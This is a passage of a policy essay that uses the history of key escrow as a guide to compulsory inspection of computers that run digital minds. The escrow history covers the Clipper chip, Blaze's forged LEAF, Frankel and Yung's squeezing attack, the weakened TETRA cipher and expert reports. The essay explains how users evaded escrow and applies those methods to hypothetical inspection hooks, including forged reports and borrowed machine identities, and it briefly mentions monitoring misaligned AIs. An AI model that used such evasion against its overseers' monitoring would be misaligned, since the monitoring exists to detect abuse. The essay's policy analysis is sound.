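# Key escrow and exceptional access as precedents for compulsory inspection of computers that run digital minds

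## Escrow, exceptional access and the proposal to inspect mind hosts

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, such as an emulated human brain or an AI whose interests matter morally. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that in an era of such minds, society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running them, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Governments have sought a similar power over private messages since 1993, when the United States announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the authorities. Those attempts are the closest available guide to whether anybody could keep compulsory access to computers out of the wrong hands and limit it to the purpose that justified it.

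People disagree about whether any digital mind exists yet. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields, and defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 4.5% chance that they would be created by 2025, and a 20% chance by 2030. Some respondents study digital minds for a living and may be more inclined than most people to think them possible.

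### The case for looking inside

The argument for monitoring starts from the concern that an owner could create a digital mind, imprison it, mistreat it, copy it against its will, manipulate it or kill it without anyone outside the computer noticing. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. The comparison is apt in at least one respect. The law gives families considerable privacy but still lets officials into the home, because a small child cannot leave or call for help.

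The worst secret abuse of digital minds could be much worse than the secret cruelty to animals that is already possible. That is a reply to sceptics who point out that few people would want a camera in every barn. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than human brains, given enough hardware, so a single calendar year might hold thousands of years of experience. They also raise the possibility of misery entirely outside the human range.

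Preventing theft is another reason for inspection. A group of copies might earn its living from the skills and knowledge that each copy has, and much of a state's wealth might consist of such minds, so one act of piracy could ruin the group or the state. It would be worse for the stolen copy, and Bostrom and Shulman write that software piracy can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. They add that misaligned or criminal AIs may need close surveillance during some phases of the transition to machine intelligence. Their most far-reaching suggestion concerns "mind crime". A sufficiently capable AI could create conscious beings within its own thoughts and abuse them, so protecting them may require monitoring for harms that occur wholly inside a mind. Inspectors would then have to examine the AI's thoughts as well as the owner's computer.

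Enforcing a limit on the number of digital minds would also require inspecting the computers that run them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever hardware is available, so a few digital minds could come to outnumber humanity in a fraction of a human lifetime. Without a limit, a universal basic income would run out of money or fall below what a human needs to live, and whoever could afford the most copies would win elections. They imagine people being able to produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably restrict the practice, perhaps by requiring a bond for each child's needs or issuing reproductive permits under a quota.

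The digital equivalent is a copy cap, a legal limit on how many instances of a digital mind may run at once. To enforce one, a regulator needs some way to inspect mind hosts, meaning all the computers, private or public, on which a digital mind runs or could run. An extra copy is easier to keep hidden than a human birth because it is just one more process on a machine that was already running. How soon this would matter depends on whether companies have reason to build conscious systems in bulk, and *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions in the field, treats the commercial value of such systems as highly uncertain.

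Bostrom and Shulman put their propositions forward "very tentatively", to invite comment, and are not ready to endorse them with confidence. A critical essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, *comment on propositions concerning digital minds and society*, drew a reply, written as if by one of the two, that describes their document as the working outline of an abandoned book. The monitoring proposition is therefore a sketch. Its one suggested safeguard is an inspector that is itself a digital mind and discards its memories of what it saw after reporting whether a crime is under way.

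A working inspection regime would need far more detail than that. Preventing abuse outright seems to require intensive monitoring of a very large number of private computers. It is unclear how this would work day to day, or how a government could do it without gaining dangerous power over everyone who owns a computer. There is some reason to ask these questions early, because a society might settle into arrangements that it could not later replace with better ones.

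*Three kinds of digital minds governance* distinguishes policies that would prevent the creation of digital minds, protect existing ones from mistreatment, or integrate them into society with rights to own property, make contracts or vote. Prevention and protection both require monitoring, enforcement or incentives, and tests that can identify digital minds. Developers who face penalties may move to another country. They may also remove the signs of a mind while keeping the morally important features, which would make the creation of digital minds harder to detect.

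### A message, two people and a warrant

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext, from which an eavesdropper learns little or nothing. A key is data that controls the scrambling or undoes it. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), a report by a committee of the main US scientific academies, compares encryption to a locked box. Ana puts a message for Ben in the box and locks it with her key, and Ben opens it with an identical one. In public-key encryption, Ben gives out boxes that lock when anyone closes them, and only he has the key that opens them.

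Breaking sound encryption by brute force means trying every possible key, which can take an extremely long time if the key is long enough. Someone who wants the message therefore has to get the key, find a flaw in the software, or capture the text before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted.

Suppose the police suspect Ana and Ben of planning a robbery, and a judge grants a warrant for their messages. If the messaging company holds the keys, it can supply the text. Investigators relied on this for years. End-to-end encryption prevents it because only the users, here Ana and Ben, hold the keys. Even if the company complies fully, it can hand over only ciphertext. The police may seize Ben's phone while it is unlocked, try to compel him to open it, or break in through a software flaw with a court's permission, but none of these is certain to work.

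Key escrow is meant to restore the old route. When Ben's phone creates his key, a copy, or some means of recovering the key, goes to a government agency or a third party that the government names. The police can then show their warrant to the escrow holder, get the key and read Ben's messages without needing his cooperation or having to tell him.

Exceptional access is any built-in means by which authorities can read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. Key escrow is one form of it. A law could also require vendors to produce plaintext when they receive a warrant, without specifying how. The National Academies took the term from a 1996 National Research Council study, which used "exceptional" in contrast to "routine". They also apply it to employers who read a worker's encrypted files, though the political dispute is about government access.

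In the early 1990s US agencies pressed hard for key escrow, but they eventually abandoned the plan. The demand for access returned as encryption spread to ordinary phones. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice issued an international statement calling on companies to give law enforcement access to content "in a readable and usable format", subject to lawful authorisation, necessity, proportionality and strong oversight (quoted by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, in 2021). The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption*, a briefing for the US Congress, reduces the dispute to two sides, those who want systems as strong as engineers can make them and those who want systems that allow access when a judicial authority approves.

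Much of the dispute is about the key opening more than the warrant allows. The warrant limits the police to Ana and Ben, and perhaps to a span of dates. In the simplest form of escrow, whoever holds the key can open everything locked with it. Lawful use then depends on the people and procedures that control the key, or on further engineering that narrows what the key can do.

The National Academies accept that exceptional access necessarily weakens security to some degree, and that its absence necessarily hampers investigations to some degree. How much security suffers depends on the technical and operational details, and their committee warned that the added risk is difficult to quantify. A finding that access carries risk is therefore little help in judging a proposal without some idea of how large the risk is under that design and what the access would achieve.

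### Counting, reading and halting

The counterpart of an escrowed key in a mind host is an inspection hook, a feature built into the hardware or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device) that lets an outside authority count, read or halt what runs there. Counting, reading and halting are very different powers, and the case for one does not automatically extend to the others.

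A hook that only counts would report how many instances of a digital mind a machine is running. A regulator could add up the reports and compare the total with a copy cap. Counting is difficult because somebody must first decide which programs are minds and whether two processes make up one mind or two. A count would also miss replacements. Shulman and Bostrom warn that economic pressure could lead to very frequent erasure of obsolete minds and their immediate replacement by newer editions. A host that deleted and replaced its occupant every hour would report the same number all day. Nor would the count show whether the occupant was in agony or running at a thousand times human speed.

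To find abuse, an inspector would ordinarily have to examine the contents of a digital mind or its virtual surroundings. Key escrow is a fairly direct precedent for this power, but a thief who exploited it would copy only a person's data, such as a letter. A digital mind is software, so a complete readout of its state could serve as a second copy of the mind. An access mechanism able to read everything would then give a thief the means to commit the act that Bostrom and Shulman compare with kidnapping.

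An inspection hook might also halt or alter a mind. Enforcement could well require this, since a regulator who discovers an unlawful copy has to act on it, and rescuing a tortured mind might begin with pausing it. Key escrow is a poor precedent for this power, because reading someone's messages with an escrowed key does not halt or alter the person.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that where most of the population is digital, security breaches "could risk mass murder or alteration". They add that an attacker can take over a country's production by hacking or replacing its digital minds and leaving the hardware intact, whereas massacring a human population destroys that production. They are discussing cybersecurity in general rather than inspection, but a halt command common to every mind host would be an obvious target for theft.

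### Three ways for access to fail

Theft by outsiders is the most familiar danger. If an escrow holder has the keys of millions of people, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service has reason to spend years trying to steal them. With mind hosts, the target might be the hook's credentials, the secret codes a machine uses to verify that an inspector is genuine. One successful theft could expose every machine that accepts those credentials.

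Authorised users can abuse an escrow system. A detective could look up a former partner, or a ministry could read its political opponents' messages. A corrupt inspector of a mind host could likewise sell copies of the minds he was meant to protect. Stronger protection against break-ins does little to prevent this, because the abuser already has access. The usual defences are logs, audits, a second person's approval and the prospect of punishment, all of which depend on someone checking how that access is used.

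Mission creep is the extension of a power or system to purposes, targets or users for which it was not first approved. It can happen without a security breach or any illegal act by officials, because the law itself can change. Bostrom and Shulman mention minimum wage laws, worker safety rules, gambling and prostitution laws and drug prohibitions as objectives that could extend to activity inside computers once most citizens and most economic activity are there. That is reasonable, since a society of digital people would still need labour law. It also means that an inspection mechanism approved to stop torture would have other potential uses from its first day, some of them unrelated to torture.

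Criminals may also evade a mandate by switching to encryption products that ignore it, and the National Academies could only speculate about how many would. Owners of mind hosts might do the same by building or importing machines without inspection hooks. Evasion makes access less useful but no safer, so law-abiding people could bear the full risk of a system that misses the worst offenders.

### Evidence by analogy

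The evidence on these failures varies in kind and strength. A laboratory test showed how the Clipper chip behaved in practice. Specialists have analysed exceptional access on paper, and others have proposed new designs in response. Intruders have broken in through interception systems already in service, while audits and court records document what officials did with access they lawfully held. Engineers are now working on inspection features for AI chips, which are the closest hardware to an inspection hook in a mind host. For digital minds, there are only untested theoretical designs. The evidence on encryption is also incomplete because, according to the National Academies, nobody carried out the National Research Council's 1996 recommendation to implement and test an exceptional access system at scale.

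No one has shown that any existing computer houses a digital mind, and no inspection regime for mind hosts exists, so we can draw lessons from the history of encryption only by analogy. Part of that history should transfer well, because agencies that guard secrets and legislatures that already hold a power tend to behave in much the same way whatever a protected system contains.

Other parts of the comparison fit badly. Ana's encryption protects her, whereas a lock on a mind host may protect the owner against the occupant, who might want an inspection or fear one. Opponents of exceptional access, including former senior US intelligence officials, also argue that investigators can manage without it because modern life produces so much other data, such as locations, contacts and commercial records. A captive mind on a disconnected machine in a cellar might produce little evidence beyond heat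 and an electricity bill, in which case this argument loses most of its force.

The LessWrong essay *comment on propositions concerning digital minds and society* objects more generally that the proposals are too close to human precedent. It argues that making sense of a radically different future will take new concepts that "won't permit reasoning by analogy". A commenter guesses that analogy does work poorly in this area, but thinks that deduction from first principles may be just as prone to error, or more so, and would rather use both.

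## The Clipper chip and what a laboratory test of it found

The Clipper chip, which the US government announced on 16 April 1993, was a tamper-resistant component for telephones and similar equipment. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, developed the technology with the FBI, the Department of Justice and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. In February 1994 NIST issued the design as the Escrowed Encryption Standard, which was voluntary for federal agencies and everyone else.

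### The case for the chip

*Key Escrowing Today*, a September 1994 article by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, describes the programme in detail. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was one of five outside experts whom the government invited to review the classified parts, and Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST. They argue that telephone calls and computer traffic need protection from eavesdroppers, but that the same protection would shield organised crime, drug dealing, fraud and terrorism from court-approved wiretaps, which they regard as essential for solving serious crimes.

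The official notice, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), adds that police had met very little encryption because it was expensive and awkward to use, but that cheaper commercial products were about to change this. The notice also stresses how much users would gain. Clipper's keys were 80 bits long, against 56 for the existing federal standard. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try, so Clipper had nearly 17 million times as many possible keys.

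Comments on the standard came from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, and nearly all of them opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had collected and forwarded 225 of these comments, so the tally partly reflects a campaign. Two hundred individuals wanted a guarantee that the standard was not a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST replied that the scheme was voluntary and that the administration did not intend to propose new laws limiting encryption, though a later administration could drop that policy.

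Others doubted that criminals would use a telephone that the government had announced it could tap. Defenders of the chip replied that the administration wanted escrowed devices to spread widely, so that strong encryption became available and affordable. This answers the objection only if the devices become so common that criminals use them without thinking about it. Because the scheme was voluntary, that would happen only if enough people chose to buy them.

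### Three keys and an access field

Suppose Ana calls Ben and both have Clipper telephones. The two devices first agree on a session key, an 80-bit number used only for that call. They then scramble the voices using this key and a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. So far this is ordinary encryption, and police tapping the line would hear only noise.

The addition is the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, a 128-bit string that each chip sends along with the encrypted call. It contains the sending chip's serial number (32 bits), the encrypted session key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), which is a short number computed from other data that lets a receiver detect changes to that data. Ben's chip will not decrypt anything until it has received a LEAF that passes its check. Ben's telephone already has the session key and doesn't need the LEAF, which is included for anyone who may be listening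 in on the call.

| Key | Who holds it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | The two telephones, for one call | That call |
| Unit key | One chip, with half of the key at each of two escrow agents | The session key inside every LEAF that the chip sends |
| Family key | Every compatible chip, and the police decryption machine | The outer layer of every LEAF |

When technicians programmed a chip, a workstation produced a random unit key and split it into two components to be held in escrow, one by NIST and the other by a division of the Treasury. The split used exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. If the unit key were 1011 and the first component 0110, the second would be 1101. Applying exclusive-or to the two components gives back 1011. Someone who stole only the second component would learn nothing about the key, because any four-bit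 key could have produced 1101 with some first component.

Clipper chips were programmed in a secure room of the kind used for top-level secrets, with officers from both escrow agents present. If one of the officers had to step out, everybody had to leave. The officers carried the key components away on floppy disks in tamper-evident packages and kept them in safes that took two people to open.

Denning and Smid describe what the police would do to listen to Ana:

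1. They obtain a court order and take it to the telephone company, which routes her calls to a monitoring site.
2. They run the scrambled call through a decrypt processor, a PC with a special board that holds the family key. It removes the outer layer of the LEAF and displays the serial number of her chip.
3. They send that number to both escrow agents, with a certificate stating the legal authority for the wiretap and how long it lasts. A government attorney confirms that an authorised wiretap is under way.
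4. Two officers from each agent bring the key components to the site by hand, check that the machine is the one named in the request, and load their disks. The machine combines the components into Ana's unit key.
5. The unit key opens the session key in each LEAF, and the session key opens both sides of the conversation. The police can also go back and decrypt calls that they taped while waiting.
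6. When the order expires, the police erase the unit key from the machine and send the escrow agents a confirmation. If none arrives, the agents alert the Department of Justice.

No official could do all this alone, so the safeguards were a serious answer to the danger of abuse by insiders. Denning and Smid say that they do not assess the effectiveness of the safeguards, and when they wrote, the government had not yet released any operational key components. The two-hour turnaround they mention was a goal for a later, automated version.

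The unit key also had the weakness of the simplest form of escrow, since it could decrypt everything its chip had ever encrypted or ever would. When an industry organisation objected, NIST answered that future designs could include technical controls. Until then, only the erasure step and its audit held the police to the dates on a warrant. A specialised laboratory with a budget of $1 million to $4 million was estimated to need between one and four years to defeat the physical protection on one version of the chip. NIST put the cost of the escrow system at $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

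### A forged field in forty-two minutes

Most of the early criticism concerned trust in the government or a cipher that outsiders could not examine. Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, studied how a Clipper device makes people send the LEAF, a question he could answer by testing the hardware he had. He published his answer in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze 1994).

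In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him sample cards to take home and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. The cards plugged into a computer and were meant for encrypting email and files. Each contained Capstone, a more complex chip related to Clipper, with the same escrow feature. Blaze could test the card with any program he wrote, whereas a Clipper telephone had no connection for an experimenter to use.

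He began by feeding the card altered or mismatched LEAFs. It rejected a LEAF with a single bit changed anywhere, one left over from an earlier session key, and one paired with the wrong initialisation vector, a starting value that the cipher needs for each session. The checksum evidently covered the LEAF's contents, the session key and the initialisation vector, so the obvious ways of cheating would fail.

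Ben's receiving chip does not have the unit key of Ana's chip, or even its serial number, so it cannot verify that the encrypted session key inside her LEAF is real. It can only test whether the 16-bit checksum is correct.

The checksum is 16 bits long, so it has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. If Ana sends a random 128-bit string in place of a LEAF, Ben's chip will decrypt it with the family key into more random bits, and the bits in the checksum's position will match by chance once in 65,536 tries on average. Ana's own card can run the same test, so she can try random strings on it until one passes and send only that one.

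Blaze timed this with a prototype card made by the company Mykotronx, attached through a card reader to a Sun workstation. Generating a string, sending it to the card and reading the result took about 38 milliseconds, and he made no effort to speed it up. The expected time for a forgery is therefore

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds,

or about 42 minutes. Some searches finish sooner and others run on, since the chance of success within the first 65,536 tries is only about 63%. The work divides almost perfectly between machines, so 60 cards would need less than 45 seconds.

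The resulting message looks legitimate to the recipient but is useless to the police. A wiretapper who removes the outer layer finds a valid checksum, a meaningless serial number and no session key. Blaze built the forgery into a simple program for storing encrypted files. Encryption ran 30 to 50 minutes behind, out of the user's sight, but the program otherwise worked exactly like the version without the forgery. He credits Ken Shirriff, who had posted the basic observation about the checksum to an internet newsgroup that January.

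Two people had an easier way if both were willing to cheat. Ana could leave out the LEAF, and Ben could have his own chip generate one and then feed it back to that chip. This took no searching, though a wiretapper would notice that the LEAF was missing.

None of this allowed anyone to read Ana's messages. The escrow feature failed because users could evade it, which hurt the police. An inspection hook that sends sealed reports for a regulator to open only with a warrant would have the same weakness. If the automatic check on those reports cannot tell real contents from random ones, the owner of a mind host could send correctly formatted nonsense for years, and nobody would know until an inspector opened a report.

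### NIST's reply and the available repairs

NIST issued its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* on 2 June 1994, when Blaze's paper was still a draft that gave the delay as 28 minutes. According to the statement, government researchers had known that a user willing to take "substantial time and trouble" could defeat the access feature, and had accepted this as one of the compromises in any design. NIST said the design still met its basic aim of providing secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps, and that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption.

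The reply is convincing for telephone calls, because callers would not wait 42 minutes to connect. Denning and Smid also note that the AT&T telephone had no outside connection for testing LEAFs and timed out if it did not receive a valid one quickly. Blaze had said that the attack was unsuited to live conversation, which he thought was perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. The reply is much less convincing for email and stored files, where a half-hour delay may not matter. Whoever first wrote the software would also bear most of the time and trouble. Blaze expected modified programs to spread among people with no special skill, as pirate cable television descramblers had.

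The point about simpler alternatives is probably true, but it is an odd defence of the scheme, because it means that careful criminals would get away and Clipper would catch only careless ones.

Production cards were to count faulty LEAFs and pause or lock after too many. Blaze had considered this and thought it hard to engineer reliably, because an attacker could inject noise into an honest user's connection until the device shut down. Making each check take two seconds would lengthen the search to about a day and a half on one card, but it would also delay every call for honest users.

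With a longer checksum of 32 bits, the same card would need about five years to find a forgery at the same speed. The 128-bit field had no spare room, but Blaze suggested leaving out 16 bits of the encrypted session key to make space. The police would then have to guess the missing bits each time, which he estimated would take well-designed hardware a few seconds at most.

Blaze's test defeated a 16-bit checksum on a card that allowed unlimited guesses, and he could see how to fix that weakness. The test did not cover key escrow in general. Blaze doubted that anyone could build an escrow system that was both generally useful and immune to every kind of evasion, because users who cooperate in cheating are very hard to stop, but he did not claim to have proved this.

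### Opening an innocent person's key

A year later, two other researchers, Frankel and Yung, found a flaw that a longer checksum would not have fixed. They worked with two Clipper chips of the type used in the AT&T telephone, mounted on a board built at GTE Laboratories. In their CRYPTO '95 paper, *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, they showed that a criminal could take a genuine LEAF from somebody else's device and attach it to his own traffic, which they called squeezing.

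Suppose Ana telephones a business that is really a front. During the call its operator, Carl, obtains a matching session key, initialisation vector and LEAF from Ana's chip. He now wants to send his own message under her LEAF. He can't simply encrypt it with his chip, because the chip generates a new initialisation vector whenever it encrypts, and Ana's LEAF would not match. Carl therefore sets his chip to decrypt, which lets him load Ana's values, and gives it a string of zeros. In the mode these chips used, the output is the stream of bits that scrambles a message. Carl combines that stream with his own text to produce a properly encrypted message that appears to come from Ana's chip. Frankel and Yung confirmed that their second chip would accept a message assembled this way.

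The police, with a valid warrant for Carl, intercept the message and open the outer layer. They find Ana's serial number and send it to the escrow agents, who follow every rule and hand over her unit key. That key opens Carl's message, but it also opens all of Ana's calls, past and future, although she only dialed a number.

This works only if Carl has the session key that matches the LEAF, so he must have taken part in Ana's call or have help from someone who did. If the two telephones negotiate each session key jointly, as the AT&T model did, the person receiving his message must also be an accomplice. Frankel and Yung imagined a criminal group running a premium-rate telephone line to collect LEAFs from callers who cared about their privacy.

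They also found an improved version of Blaze's trick for two conspirators. Each generates a LEAF from a second, related key and swaps it in just before transmission. A wiretapper sees a LEAF that passes inspection but recovers a key that does not decrypt the call. The method works in real time whatever the size of the checksum, and a limit on faulty LEAFs does not stop it.

The squeezing attack matters because it can lead officials who are behaving properly to harm a bystander. Frankel and Yung point out that the FBI's own requirements included verifying that an intercepted communication belonged to the person named in the order, which the LEAF could not establish. An inspection hook on mind hosts would have the same problem. If an owner could attach another machine's identity to his own reports, inspectors with a lawful order to read out the mind on one computer might read out a different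 mind instead. They would then hold a complete copy of someone who had not been accused of anything.

Like the short checksum, this was avoidable. Frankel and Yung suggest having the tamper-resistant chip compute the session key from the identities of both sender and receiver, so that a LEAF from one pair of devices would be useless to any other. To stop the two conspirators, the chips would also have to authenticate the messages and the parties. They argue that the designers had not understood well enough what an escrow system needed.

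### How the scheme ended

According to Blaze, AT&T was the only company to make a full product based on Clipper's escrow system. In 1992 it announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with the ordinary federal cipher and no escrow. The government worried that the device would hinder its wiretaps, so it persuaded AT&T to switch to the Clipper chip and promised in return to buy a significant number of the devices at more than $1,000 each.

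The government's main leverage was its control over exports. US law treated encryption as a munition, so a company could sell strong products freely at home but needed a State Department licence to ship them abroad. The government planned to make escrowed products easier to export. This put pressure on manufacturers, who wanted to sell one product worldwide, but gave customers no reason to want the chip. By then software could encrypt at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required special hardware.

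Officials tried again over the next few years with revised schemes called "key recovery". By the end of the decade they had given up, and the government relaxed the export rules so that mass-market products could include strong cryptography without a special licence. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998. NIST did not withdraw the *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) until 19 October 2015, according to the standard's official record.

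In 2011, Blaze thought that his paper might have hastened the end of escrow, but that escrow would have failed anyway. He gave two reasons unrelated to checksums. One was the risk that keys would be stolen from the escrow agents' growing database, which panels of specialists discussed at length in 1997 and 2015. The other was that buyers would never have paid for hardware to do what software did for free.

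The second reason has little force against a compulsory scheme. Nobody had to buy a Clipper telephone, and most people did not want one. A government that required inspection hooks in every mind host would not need to win customers, although the requirement would still burden owners and give them a reason to look elsewhere. Clipper's commercial failure is therefore weaker evidence against such a scheme than the two laboratory results, which show what users could do to the device once they had it.

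Blaze adds that the disaster the police had predicted did not happen. Investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the latest official report he had, and it never kept them from the evidence. His explanation is that the readable text, or the key to it, usually sits on an ordinary computer that the police can reach by other means. The figures predate the routine use of end-to-end encryption on ordinary telephones, and they omit any wiretaps that the police never requested because they expected to hear only noise. Blaze himself calls his account an idiosyncratic war story.

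### A weakened cipher in police radios

Clipper's designers announced that the government would have access and then let an outsider test the mechanism. The makers of TETRA, a radio standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published in 1995, did neither. Police forces in much of the world use TETRA, as do armed forces, railways, and pipeline and electricity companies. Its ciphers were secret, and manufacturers could see them only after signing a strict confidentiality agreement.

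In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue published the first thorough public analysis of TETRA. They bought a common Motorola radio and broke into its software through a programming flaw. They then measured tiny differences in how long the processor took to decrypt, and used them to recover the key that protected the cipher code. This gave them three of the four TETRA ciphers.

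One of the three, TEA1, had a published key length of 80 bits. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-24402* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, records that the cipher compresses this to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, some 281 trillion times fewer than 80 bits would give, and the researchers could find the correct key in under a minute on a standard laptop. They concluded that somebody had weakened the cipher on purpose. Midnight Blue says the compression step has no purpose except to shrink the key.

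ETSI does not really deny this. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, told the journalist Kim Zetter that the cipher could not have been exported with a full-strength key. In her *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, he objects to the word "backdoor" and suggests that 32 bits was probably adequate 25 years earlier. The researchers responded by running the attack on a laptop from 1998. According to Crypto Museum, one of the cipher's developers says that the reduction was a condition of export approval and was obvious from the specification, but only people bound to secrecy could read it. Zetter suggested to Murgatroyd that a pipeline operator buying TEA1 radios could not have learned that stronger ciphers existed, and he agreed.

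Unlike key escrow, TEA1 had no escrow agents, warrants or unit keys, and anybody who knew about the shortened key could listen in. Murgatroyd would not say whether governments wanted the weakness for their own eavesdropping. If they did, they chose a form of access that was also open to every foreign intelligence service able to reverse-engineer a radio. Midnight Blue has no hard evidence that anyone used the weakness, but recording and decrypting radio traffic leaves no trace, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

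Blaze found Clipper's flaw within about a year of the announcement, using a card from the NSA and an ordinary workstation. TEA1's flaw lasted more than a quarter of a century in radios that controlled trains and power stations. The ciphers may have been designed with similar care, but they clearly differed in whether an outsider could get at the design without breaking into it first. Inspection hooks in mind hosts might be equally secret, since a regulator could argue, as NIST did of Skipjack, that publishing the design would help people build versions without the access feature.

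ETSI has since produced three replacement ciphers and is keeping those secret too. Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended this. He accepted that ETSI was free to publish the ciphers but, when Zetter asked, said he did not know why it didn't.

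## Expert analysis of exceptional access, the redesigns and the replies

Blaze, Frankel and Yung found faults in one chip, and each fault could be repaired. In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and security engineers, including Blaze, asked whether any system of this kind could be secure. Their report, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), examined what the US government required of the key recovery schemes it was then promoting as successors to Clipper. It left aside the details of particular products, so its findings would also cover products that did not exist yet. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) reissued the report a year later with answers to their critics.

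The government wanted access to almost everything that anyone encrypted, including live calls, within two hours at any time of day and without the user's knowledge. A company that keeps spare keys for its own files needs none of this. It can put them in a bank's safe deposit box, and the manager who fetches one will probably know the employee who lost the original. A safe deposit box would be too slow for police who need a key within two hours, day or night. Secret access also excludes the key's owner, the person most likely to notice misuse.

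Most of the technical objections follow from these requirements, and they weaken if the authorities accept less. Every redesign engineers have proposed since then gives something up, such as speed, secrecy, low cost or the ability to read everything.

### Keys that no longer exist

Modern messaging programs delete their keys as they go. At the start of a session, Ana's phone and Ben's phone each pick a secret random number and send the other a value computed from it. Both phones can then compute the same session key, but an eavesdropper who saw the two values cannot.

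A toy version uses powers of 5 and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Ana picks 6 as her secret power and sends 5^6 mod 23 = 8. Ben picks 15 as his and sends 5^15 mod 23 = 19. Ana raises Ben's value to her secret power, 19^6 mod 23 = 2, and Ben raises hers to his, 8^15 mod 23 = 2, so their session key is 2. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out a secret power from the value sent.

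When the session ends, both phones delete the secret numbers and the key. Someone who later seizes a phone or breaks into the company's servers can't open the recorded conversation, because nothing that opens it still exists. This property, called forward secrecy, limits a thief to messages sent between the break-in and its discovery.

Key escrow requires a way to decrypt a conversation later. The usual method is to encrypt the session key a second time, with the escrow agent's public key, and send it with the message. The agent's private key can then decrypt every message sent this way, so a thief who steals it can read even messages he recorded years earlier. *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann, 2015), which the 1997 report's eleven authors wrote with four others, says that exceptional access would force a reversal of the move to forward secrecy.

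The conflict between escrow and forward secrecy is partly a matter of degree. If an escrow agent changed keys every month and destroyed each one after a year, a thief who stole the keys would get about a year of messages. The 2015 group conceded this, writing that a police demand to look back one year puts one year of data at risk. Escrow with a fixed period only delays forward secrecy, provided that the agent destroys every old key and every backup.

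Authenticated encryption raises a different problem because it uses one temporary key both to hide a message and to show that nobody has altered it. When Ben's phone accepts a message, he can infer that Ana sent it, because only the two of them have the key. If an escrow agent also has the key, the agent or anyone who steals the key can write messages that Ben's phone will accept as Ana's. Ana's lawyer could then argue that the police wrote any incriminating messages.

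Designers could return to separate keys for encrypting and authenticating messages, but the 2015 group thought this would double the computing work and give programmers more chances to make mistakes. Alternatively, the escrow agent could decrypt the message and give the police only the text, but the agent would still have the key. The problem would be worse on a mind host, because a key meant for reading a digital mind might also let its holder write to it.

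### Complexity, scale and one very valuable key

Flaws in encryption systems can stay hidden for a long time. Needham and Schroeder published a protocol for exchanging keys in 1978, and Gavin Lowe found a flaw in it 17 years later. The Heartbleed bug, a missing check on the length of some data, went unnoticed for two years in encryption software that many websites use, and left 17% of all sites open to data theft. Abelson and colleagues thought any key recovery system would probably contain at least one such hidden weakness, and noted that even the NSA's design had several. Neumann and his co-authors add that police would use the access feature in secret, which makes it harder to test.

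The argument that added complexity makes systems less secure is sound, but it applies to every new feature. Web encryption was complicated too, but its benefits were obvious, so specialists did not recommend giving it up after the Heartbleed bug. The 1997 group deliberately left the benefits of access out of its analysis.

They point out that, for each request, a recovery centre would have to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the dates, find the right key, deliver it securely to the right people and keep a record. More than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies might send requests, and the centre would have two hours to answer each one. Checking an officer's identity electronically also requires a key, and anyone who stole it could forge requests for many other keys.

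The 1997 group's most serious objection is that stored keys let a thief gain far more from a single theft. Suppose 100 million people have phones, and each phone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken into in a given year. On average, 100,000 people a year lose their data. Now suppose the phones cannot be broken into individually, but a thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of stealing an escrow key that opens all of them. The average loss is still 100,000 people a year, but it comes from a rare theft that affects all 100 million at once. The escrow system is probably worse than the equal averages suggest, because thieves would put far more effort into stealing a key that opens every phone.

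Splitting the key between two agents, as Clipper did, makes theft harder. Abelson and colleagues reply that it at least doubles the agents' costs, and that somebody must still combine the halves quickly whenever police need them. Neumann and his co-authors think the demand for speed would make both splitting and offline storage impractical. This objection would be much weaker if the government were willing to wait a week for its keys.

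### Every government's key

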